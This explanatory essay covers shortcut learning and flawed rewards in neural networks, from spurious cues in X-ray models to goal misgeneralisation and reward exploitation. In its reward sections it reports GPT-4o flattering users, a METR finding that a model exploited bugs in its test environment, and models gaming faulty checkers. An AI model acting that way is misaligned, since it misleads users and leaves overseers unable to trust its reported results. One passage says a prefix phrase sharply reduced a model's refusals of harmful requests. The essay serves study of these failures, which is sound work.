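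One reason is that training tends to find simple patterns first, as *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes in its review of earlier work. Once a network predicts well from one pattern, its errors are small, so it learns little about a second. Suppose a network starts by giving every answer a probability of 50%, so its error on each image is 0.5. Once it has learned the digits and gives the correct answer 99%, its error is 0.01, and the corrections that could teach it about trucks are 50 times smaller. Kamin found the same effect, called blocking, in animals.

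Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously define this preference in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and show that a basic kind of network has it. Larger networks are harder to analyse, so the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments with artificial images.

The preference is often useful. Many researchers think it helps networks learn patterns that apply to new cases, since a simple explanation is less likely to be an accident of the training data. But it does harm when the simple pattern is spurious. For example, a metal marker looks nearly the same in every X-ray from one hospital, while pneumonia can look different in every patient.

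### Why the usual test doesn't reveal the problem

Engineers normally set aside part of their data before training and test the model on it afterwards. This protects against overfitting, which happens when a model memorises chance details of the training examples. A network that had memorised 7,000 X-rays would fail on the 3,000 set aside.

A shortcut is different because it runs through the whole dataset rather than appearing by accident in particular examples. If an engineer randomly splits the first hospital's X-rays into training and test sets, the scanner will match the diagnosis in about 95% of each set, so a model that relies on the scanner will score about 95% on the test. If she also tests a model that uses only the lung sign, it will score 85%, and she will choose the scanner-based model, which fails at the second hospital.

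She could find the fault by looking separately at the 5% of test images in which the scanner is misleading, because the model gets all of them wrong. But she would first have to suspect the scanner. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with perfect accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut even within a single hospital. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

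### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Engineers first train most current models on a large, varied collection of data, then train them further for a particular task. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both started with networks already trained on ImageNet, a large database of ordinary photographs, and their models still learned the shortcuts.

X-ray models still do much worse on data from elsewhere. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several types of network on four public datasets. The best had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94 on new images from the dataset they learned from, but every type did markedly worse on the other datasets. Scores fell most on a measure that penalises false alarms. On that measure, models trained on the Spanish dataset PadChest scored more than 0.5 lower on two of the other datasets. Shortcuts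 may not explain the whole drop, since the measure also depends on how common each disease is and how each hospital labels its images.

Language models have seen far more varied data, but they can learn shortcuts too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether these models associate a sentence's grammatical form with its topic. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?", and a model that had learned to link this form with geography answered "France" to both.

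In the main experiment, the researchers further trained three sizes of the open language model OLMo-2 on 21,606 factual statements, such as which country a place is in. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on facts written in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, answered correctly at the following rates.

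| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same type | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model answered just as well when the sentence meant the opposite, and much worse when the form was unfamiliar for that subject. It mostly failed on nonsense, though, so the question about Paris being clouded is not typical of this experiment. The smaller models also lost a lot of accuracy when the pattern changed, so using a larger model did not prevent the problem.

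But the sentences were deliberately vague. In one, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. The form of the sentence was therefore one of the few clues to which fact the researchers wanted, so it was reasonable for the model to use it. The experiment shows that a language model will learn such a link when its training data contain it, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training data contain such links.

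Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them. The models judged whether tweets were positive or negative, following reworded instructions. OLMo-2's accuracy was 0.85 when the instructions followed a familiar pattern and 0.48 when the pattern was unfamiliar. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what data these models were trained on.

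Another reason for caution is that some of the drop may come from how the researchers sorted the questions. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the answer was wrong. If some instructions are harder for a model than others, for whatever reason, it will probably also do worse on slightly reworded versions of the hard ones.

In the last experiment, which concerned safety, OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers began each request with a phrase common in a part of the training data without refusals, the model refused only 2.5%. It still refused 35.7% when they replaced the phrase's words with synonyms in the same order, which suggests that grammatical form alone was not responsible. Random words of the same type brought refusals down to 21.5%, so form may have played some part, but the exact words clearly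 mattered more.

The study did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 are well behind the leading models of 2026. The results are a reason to test newer models for this shortcut, but they are not evidence that newer models use it.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Language models that respond to the form of a sentence resemble the people who judged strings by familiar letter pairs. Both learned fragments that worked well enough on the examples they had seen, and neither can readily report what they learned. Nobody could read the cues from the 6,963,081 parameters of Zech and colleagues' network, so the researchers had to infer the cues from its behaviour, as psychologists do with people.

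However, a network that learns from labelled examples doesn't choose what it sees, so the hot stove effect can't arise from its own behaviour. It can still inherit the effects of other people's decisions, as with the asthmatic patients. (A system that learns from rewards does affect its own experience, which brings other problems.)

The X-ray network also can't experiment. A climber who wonders whether colour matters can try a small red hold, but the network can't get a picture of the same patient from the other scanner. Being able to experiment helps people less in implicit learning, since a person who hasn't noticed a cue has no reason to test it. Researchers can intervene on a network much more easily than on a person. DeGrave and colleagues could replace a thousand random patches in an X-ray and see how the network's answer changed each time, without the network learning anything from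 the test.

Prior knowledge is probably the largest difference between people and image models. A radiologist knows that pneumonia is in the lungs and that a metal marker can't cause it. Zech and colleagues point out that standard image networks have no such information. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about causes, but this doesn't guarantee that they will use the relevant information. OLMo-2 had already been trained on three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) when Shaib and colleagues trained it further, and it still picked up the sentence patterns in their data.

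This much experience also makes faint cues usable. Suppose some detail of an X-ray matches the diagnosis 51% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A radiologist who has seen 1,000 patients could not distinguish this from luck, because chance alone often produces a difference of one or two percentage points. Over 100,000 X-rays, one point is more than six times the typical chance variation, so a network could learn it. A network with enough data can therefore combine many weak spurious patterns that no human would notice, while a person is misled only by fairly strong ones.

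## What can go wrong when an AI system learns from rewards?

The X-ray models learned from examples labeled with a diagnosis. In reinforcement learning, a system instead tries things out and receives a score, called a reward, for the result. A training program then adjusts the system to increase that score. Researchers have long trained game-playing agents this way, and companies now use the method in the later stages of training language models.

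### How a reward changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for language models. The company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. One common method compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the formula:

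advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and an automatic checker gives 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the other six. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

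The advantage applies to the whole answer. If a correct answer opens with a compliment and contains two mistakes that happen to cancel out, training reinforces the compliment and the mistakes along with the good steps.

Over many answers, the advantages for parts that have nothing to do with the reward should add up to about zero. This happens if the compliment appears in one of the two correct answers and three of the six wrong ones (1.73 − 3 × 0.58). If it appears in both correct answers and only two wrong ones, its advantages add up to 2.3, and the model will give more compliments. Training on more problems will correct this if it was a coincidence, but not if compliments and correct answers keep appearing together.

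As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the size of the change depends on how much the result differs from what the learner usually gets. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Unlike the X-ray network, this model learns from answers it generates itself. If it uses a method in only 1% of its answers, there is a 92% chance that none of the eight will use it. A few early failures can make a good method so rare that the model hardly ever tries it again, which is the hot stove effect.

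### A correct reward that fits two goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the researchers' goal. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

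The agent could still avoid obstacles as well as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, they also let it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

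The agent could not learn from the training rewards which goal was right, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together. Similarly, the volunteers in the staring experiment got correct feedback but could improve by following the order of the trials. Models that learn from labelled data pick up shortcuts for the same reason, but an agent with the wrong goal can use all its skills to pursue it.

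Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent signs of progress. In another game, the agent got rewards only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

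Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. We would expect something like this from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, since occasionally presenting one cue without the other can shift credit between them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could find coins anywhere in a level if the coin's position had varied within the last 20% of the level during training. But in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

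These agents were small networks that each learned one game from its images. The experiments show that a correct reward can teach the wrong goal, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in today's language models.

### Rewards for approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

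Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery, and that users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The CoinRun agent scored poorly on its own reward once the coin was moved. A model that flatters people who like flattery still scores well, but its reward measures approval, which isn't the same as help.

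OpenAI also says each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer to someone with a bad business plan scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Share of the reward that depends on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
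| 35% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Suppose approval starts at 20% of the reward and two changes each add 15 percentage points. It takes both changes for the flattering answer to earn more reward than the honest one.

Clicks are prompt and clear feedback, but they usually come before the user knows whether the advice was good. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may like an encouraging answer and regret quitting a year later. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first statement about the GPT-4o update, which admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An emergency physician has the same difficulty, because she sees only how patients respond at first.

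OpenAI's review before the launch had a similar weakness, because it relied partly on user approval, which had also helped to train the model. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the launch.

This is the company's own early assessment. The company had made several changes at once, so nobody can tell from the assessment how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal.

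Developers can also use an AI model as the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak AI judge scored medical answers against a checklist. During training, the share of newly credited checklist items that the answers hadn't actually met rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share showed no such rise. But other AI judges, comparing answers without the checklist, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the checklist itself was probably a poor measure of quality. In another study, a model trained with a more careful judge learned to write answers that also fooled the judge the researchers used as their standard.

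### Exploiting the scorer

A system can also score well by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow, and METR detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

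| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tests are reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Based on other evidence, METR thought the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

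OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR tested a finished model, so its results can't show which part of the training led to the cheating. It also notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

Penalising the cheating that people detect may not solve the problem, because a model could learn from the penalty either not to cheat or not to get caught, much as the CoinRun reward was consistent with two goals. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

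### Random errors and exploitable errors

The scorers that assign rewards make mistakes even when the AI system isn't exploiting them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of mistake matters more than how often it occurs. This fits Hogarth and colleagues' distinction between random error and systematic mismatch.

If a checker gives the wrong verdict at random 40% of the time, correct answers still earn a reward more often than wrong ones, 60% of the time compared with 40%. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's accuracy on a maths test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

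Random errors aren't always so harmless. In the same study, a different model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. In another study, random errors lowered performance by up to 30.7 percentage points, partly because of how the researchers set up the training.

Systematic errors can be much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that checkers that consistently misjudge answers with a certain property can slow training, stop it early or ruin it. In Gupta and Joshi's controlled experiments on arithmetic problems, a model trained with a sound checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer that began with a particular word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With a different word, it fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to produce the word instead of solving the problem.

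Answers that exploit a fault in the checker can start out rare and become common, because training repeats whatever earned a reward. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a feature the checker always accepts, while 60% of the other answers are correct. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies the share of each type of answer by its success rate, then scales the shares to add up to 100%. The ratio of answers with the feature to other answers grows by a factor of 1/0.6 each round, so answers with the feature make up more than half of the total after 14 rounds. If the checker accepted the feature only half the time, those answers would be rewarded less often than the others and would eventually disappear. In the arithmetic experiments too, the AI system did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

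A model also has to come across a fault before it can exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that faulty software tests raised training rewards by 8.37 points in one experiment, but the model's accuracy on separate tests barely changed. The model kept benefiting from the faults but didn't learn to seek them out.

### Better scores from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can learn even from rewards that ignore its answers and so can't distinguish good ones from bad. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before this training, it answered 49.4% of them correctly.

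| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone (50%) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Qwen's advantage shrank on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards were clearly best there, while the other kinds changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

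Shao and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a useful habit Qwen already had. Before training, 65% of its answers contained computer code, although it couldn't run any. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. If its accuracy on each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised its overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

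The researchers also made every answer begin with a sentence about using the programming language Python, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points and lowered a Llama model's by 21.6. When answers with code earned no reward, rewarding the right format no longer helped Qwen. But rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation.

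Random rewards can strengthen an existing habit because of clipping, a safety limit in the training method that discourages each word's probability from moving too far in one update. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A word that starts at a probability of 50% can reach the limit in both directions, at 60% and 40%. A word that starts at 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the upper limit, so only the lower limit can affect it. On average, clipping therefore makes words that were already likely even more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

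Wu and colleagues think Qwen mainly remembered the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Neither model could do this on a newer set of problems, which is strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that this kind of training leads Qwen to retrieve stored answers.

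Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems to rule out memorization. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. However, these problems were long calculations, unlike the varied problems in MATH-500, and the correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers. The different task could partly explain why the results differed from those on MATH-500.

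Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score of 49.4% was probably too low. Before any training, Qwen scored much higher when they left out the standard chat format, so some of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format.

Leakage doesn't explain all the gains from random rewards, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated problems. They compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after it had started on more specialised data. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier version's rose by 2.9.

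Mao and colleagues even replaced the questions with random text. As long as the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The best run overstates performance, since choosing it requires knowing the right answers. But the random text contained no problem to remember, so the model must have been using an ability it already had.

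The researchers still disagree about how this works. According to Mao and colleagues, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping doesn't explain the gains and that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers. Mao and colleagues reply that their two OLMo versions learned from identical answers and still improved by different amounts.

Whatever the explanation, a higher score after training doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. Testing a new reward only on Qwen is like testing a cold remedy only on people who would have recovered anyway. This is a serious problem for the field, because of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen don't necessarily mean the model has become more capable.

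### The same rewards under different instructions

The way instructions describe a task can also affect what a model learns from a reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports experiments in which some models learned to exploit their scorer during training. These models then misbehaved more in other tests, while models that never learned to exploit the scorer did not. When the training instructions presented the exploitation as acceptable, models that learned it misbehaved in other tests about as little as models that never did.

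*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes similar instructions for programming tasks. One tells the model to make sure a test passes, "even if this means not writing a general solution".

A likely reason is that the instruction changes what the reward can teach. If someone asks for a working program and the model earns a reward by tricking the test, it can learn a general habit of ignoring what people want. If the instruction asks only for a passing test, the same trick also follows the instruction, so the reward need not teach that habit. The model learns the trick either way, so this method limits the damage without improving the scorer.

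*Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on invented documents which taught it that exploiting a scorer is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view in debates and approved of its own exploits, but the documents, unlike the instructions, did not stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

### Are automatically checked rewards kind?

Maths problems and programming tasks look like kind learning environments for AI. A program can check an answer against the key or run code through tests, so the model gets a clear reward for every attempt. Such feedback is good by Hogarth's first definition as long as it is also accurate, but the environment is kind by his second definition only if earning the reward in training matches what people want from the model later.

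Automatic checks often fall short of this. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that maths checkers had rejected. It found that 38.5% were correct, and had often been rejected because they were in an unexpected format. Software tests tend to have the opposite problem, passing solutions that are wrong. Researchers searched for faults in a popular set of programming tasks, and for 28.5% of the tasks they sampled, they found an incorrect solution that passed the tests.

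A check can also work perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only how they classified individual cases. One model listed the classifications instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a mathematical proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the problem someone wanted to solve.

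The training tasks also have to match the later ones. The game detected perfectly whether the CoinRun agent had reached the coin, but the environment was still wicked because the coin was always in the same place. A model that learns long division from a reliable answer key is in a kind environment if people will use it for long division. If they also want it to notice when a question makes no sense, but every training question made sense, it can't learn to do so from its rewards.

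An environment can also become more wicked as the model learns. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a model earned rewards for agreeing with its own most common answer. About 80% of the rewards were accurate at first, but this fell to 48% within about 260 rounds of training, while the average reward kept rising. Anyone who watched only the rewards would have thought the model was getting better.

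## How can a wicked learning environment be made kinder?

Hogarth and colleagues suggest that people should sometimes build a kind environment on purpose, since accurate judgment depends on one. The fix depends on what is wrong with the feedback. An employer who never hears about the applicants she rejected needs those missing outcomes. A climber whose large holds are all red sees every outcome, but needs somebody to repaint the holds so that he can tell whether size or color matters.

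### Finding out about the missing cases

The simplest remedy for missing outcomes is to collect them. An emergency department can phone its patients a month later or ask their doctors what the illness turned out to be. This takes staff time and the patients' consent, and the patients the department can't reach may differ from the rest, partly because some have died.

Follow-up can't help when the outcome never happened. If a lender turns someone down, nobody can look up whether she would have repaid the loan. The lender can find out only by lending to some applicants it would normally reject. If it chooses them at random, they should be a fair sample of that group.

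For the employer with the harder job, 22 of the 50 applicants who pass her test could do the work, compared with 8 of the 50 who fail. Suppose she gives ten of her 50 jobs to randomly chosen applicants who failed. She should expect 1.6 good workers among them, compared with 4.4 among ten who passed, so she would lose about three good hires. If the test were useless, she would lose none on average, because both groups would do equally well. After five rounds, she could compare 50 hires who failed the test with 200 who passed. The gap between 16% and 44% would be more than four times the typical chance variation, but she would have given up about 14 good hires to learn this.

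An engineer can use the same method to fill gaps in a model's training data. Suppose a lender's model rejects 5,000 applicants a year, and the lender accepts a random 2% of them anyway. Each of those 100 borrowers then counts 50 times in the next round of training, to represent the applicants the lender still rejected. This removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. If 30 of the 100 default, the true default rate among all 5,000 could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%.

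The borrowers who default may also end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. The lender could limit the harm by accepting only people just below its cut-off, but it would then learn little about those further below. The limits are stricter in medicine. No hospital could send asthmatic patients with pneumonia home at random to find out how many would die, so someone has to correct the model using medical knowledge instead.

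A learner who gave up on an option after a bad start can also explore at random, for example by giving a rejected supplier one order in ten. A language model can explore maths problems without harming anyone, but it needs computing time. If it uses a method in only 1% of its answers, it has to write about 230 answers to have a 90% chance of trying that method at least once. More attempts won't help if the model never uses the method.

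### Separating cues that go together

The most reliable way to separate two cues that always appear together is to assign one of them by chance. The employer who mentors everyone she hires could toss a coin to decide whether each new hire gets a mentor. She could then compare the unmentored hires with the applicants she rejected, who work elsewhere without mentors. If her test is useless and 70% of people do well without a mentor, about 17 or 18 of 25 unmentored hires will succeed, and the rejected applicants will succeed at the same rate.

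Flipping a coin to decide who gets a mentor also accounts for influences she hasn't thought of. Some hires may have a more patient manager or live closer to work, but they are about as likely to get a mentor as not. This is especially useful when people learn implicitly. However, half of her hires must go without a mentor while she finds out whether mentoring helps.

Engineers usually can't change which scanner a hospital used for past patients, but they can edit the images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes such editing as a way to remove features. If an engineer randomly varies the brightness of X-rays without changing their labels, the model can't rely on brightness. It can still rely on a metal marker, so the engineer has to choose edits that break the spurious pattern.

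Removing a cue can also make a model less accurate where the cue helped. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, discuss networks that recognise objects mainly by surface texture, whereas people usually rely on shape. On images where the two conflicted, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Training on pictures without their original textures raised this to 81.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 60.3%.

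### Birds on the wrong background

Another approach keeps the images unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts in training. To test it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups.

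| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. A network could misclassify all 56 waterbirds on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the network does worst. If that figure is 90%, the network should be right at least 90% of the time on any mixture of the four groups, whereas average accuracy describes only the mixture in the training data.

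Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised

max over groups (average error in the group)

The researchers used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high error as training goes on. They compared it with a simpler method that draws images from the four groups equally often.

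Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers extract into an answer. They first trained the whole network in the ordinary way, then discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0% | 63.7% |
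| Drawing equally from each group (Sagawa and colleagues) | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The remedies lower average accuracy because the background is a good clue in images like those in the training set. In the invented X-ray example, a model that used the lung sign instead of the scanner would likewise lose some accuracy at the first hospital and do much better at the second.

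Group DRO did not work well on its own. The networks were large enough to memorise the training images, including the rare ones, so training error was close to zero in every group and giving some groups more weight made almost no difference. In another task, networks judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. Group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty for large parameters, which prevents memorisation, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training.

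Last-layer retraining works because ordinary training has already taught the networks to recognise the birds. In a preliminary experiment, a network's accuracy in the worst group was 73.8% with the usual backgrounds, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did little better, at 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

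This also qualifies the earlier finding that networks learned nothing useful from photographs when a handwritten digit gave the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits that gave the right answer only 95% or 99% of the time. As in CoinRun, a few exceptions during training made a large difference, and a new last layer could then get the answer from the photographs with high accuracy.

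*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. Training the new classifier on features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

A medical teacher can do something similar by showing her students as many unusual cases as typical ones. She would also have to tell them how common each kind of case really is, or they might expect to see rare diseases more often than they will.

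But the teacher has to know which cases are unusual, and the engineer has to know that backgrounds are a problem before she can sort images by background. Group labels cover only the cues somebody has named, unlike a coin toss, which also balances cues nobody suspects. *Just Train Twice*, a method in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, tries to avoid the need for labels by using a first model to find the difficult images, then giving those images more weight when training a second. It reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds without group labels for the training images. However, its designers still used labelled groups to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues say that almost every method in this field does the same.

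### Learning from several environments

Trainee doctors often rotate between hospitals. A sign that predicts pneumonia equally well in all of them is more likely to come from the disease than a sign that works in only one, which may come from local habits. Engineers often lose the chance to make this comparison when they pool data from several sources and shuffle it.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed keeping training data from different sources separate. They imagine a network learning to tell cows from camels in photographs from two countries. Cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow photographs from the first country and 90% of those from the second. Suppose camels stand on sand equally often. The best weight for the background, as a log-odds, is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in the first country and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in the second. The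 best weight for the animal's shape is the same in both, so a program could learn to rely on the shape and ignore the background.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that allow the same classifier to be the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope)²]

The slope is how fast the error in an environment would change if someone scaled all the model's outputs slightly up or down. If a model uses only the background, with a weight of 1.7, it is too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second, so it is penalized in both. The number λ sets how much stability matters compared with accuracy.

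Stability can also point towards causes. Suppose rainfall raises a river and a gauge measures the river's level, with some random error at each step. In an example with this structure, Arjovsky and colleagues show that the best prediction of the level from both cues is

level = rainfall / (*v* + 1) + gauge × *v* / (*v* + 1)

where *v* is the variance in both the rainfall and its effect on the river. The gauge gets 91% of the weight when *v* is 10 and 95% when it is 20. If the model uses rainfall alone, the best weight is 1 in both places. The prediction from rainfall is less accurate in ordinary conditions, but it still works if someone moves the needle on the gauge.

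The strength of the spurious pattern has to differ between environments. Two random halves of the same dataset don't help, because every pattern is equally strong in both. Similarly, a method that looks for stable patterns would keep the asthma rule if every hospital sent asthmatics to intensive care.

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a task from handwritten digits. A network must classify each digit as below five or not, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. A network that recognised every digit correctly would match 75% of the labels in both training and the test, while one that used the colour would match 85% in training and 10% in the test.

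Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included this test in DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets for comparing methods under the same conditions. The other datasets had environments such as photographs and cartoons. The researchers trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, hiding one environment at a time and training on the rest. They also compared ways of choosing each method's settings, such as λ. The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments.

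| Method | Seven datasets, settings chosen on training environments | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training environments | Seven datasets, settings chosen on the hidden environment | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 61.2% |

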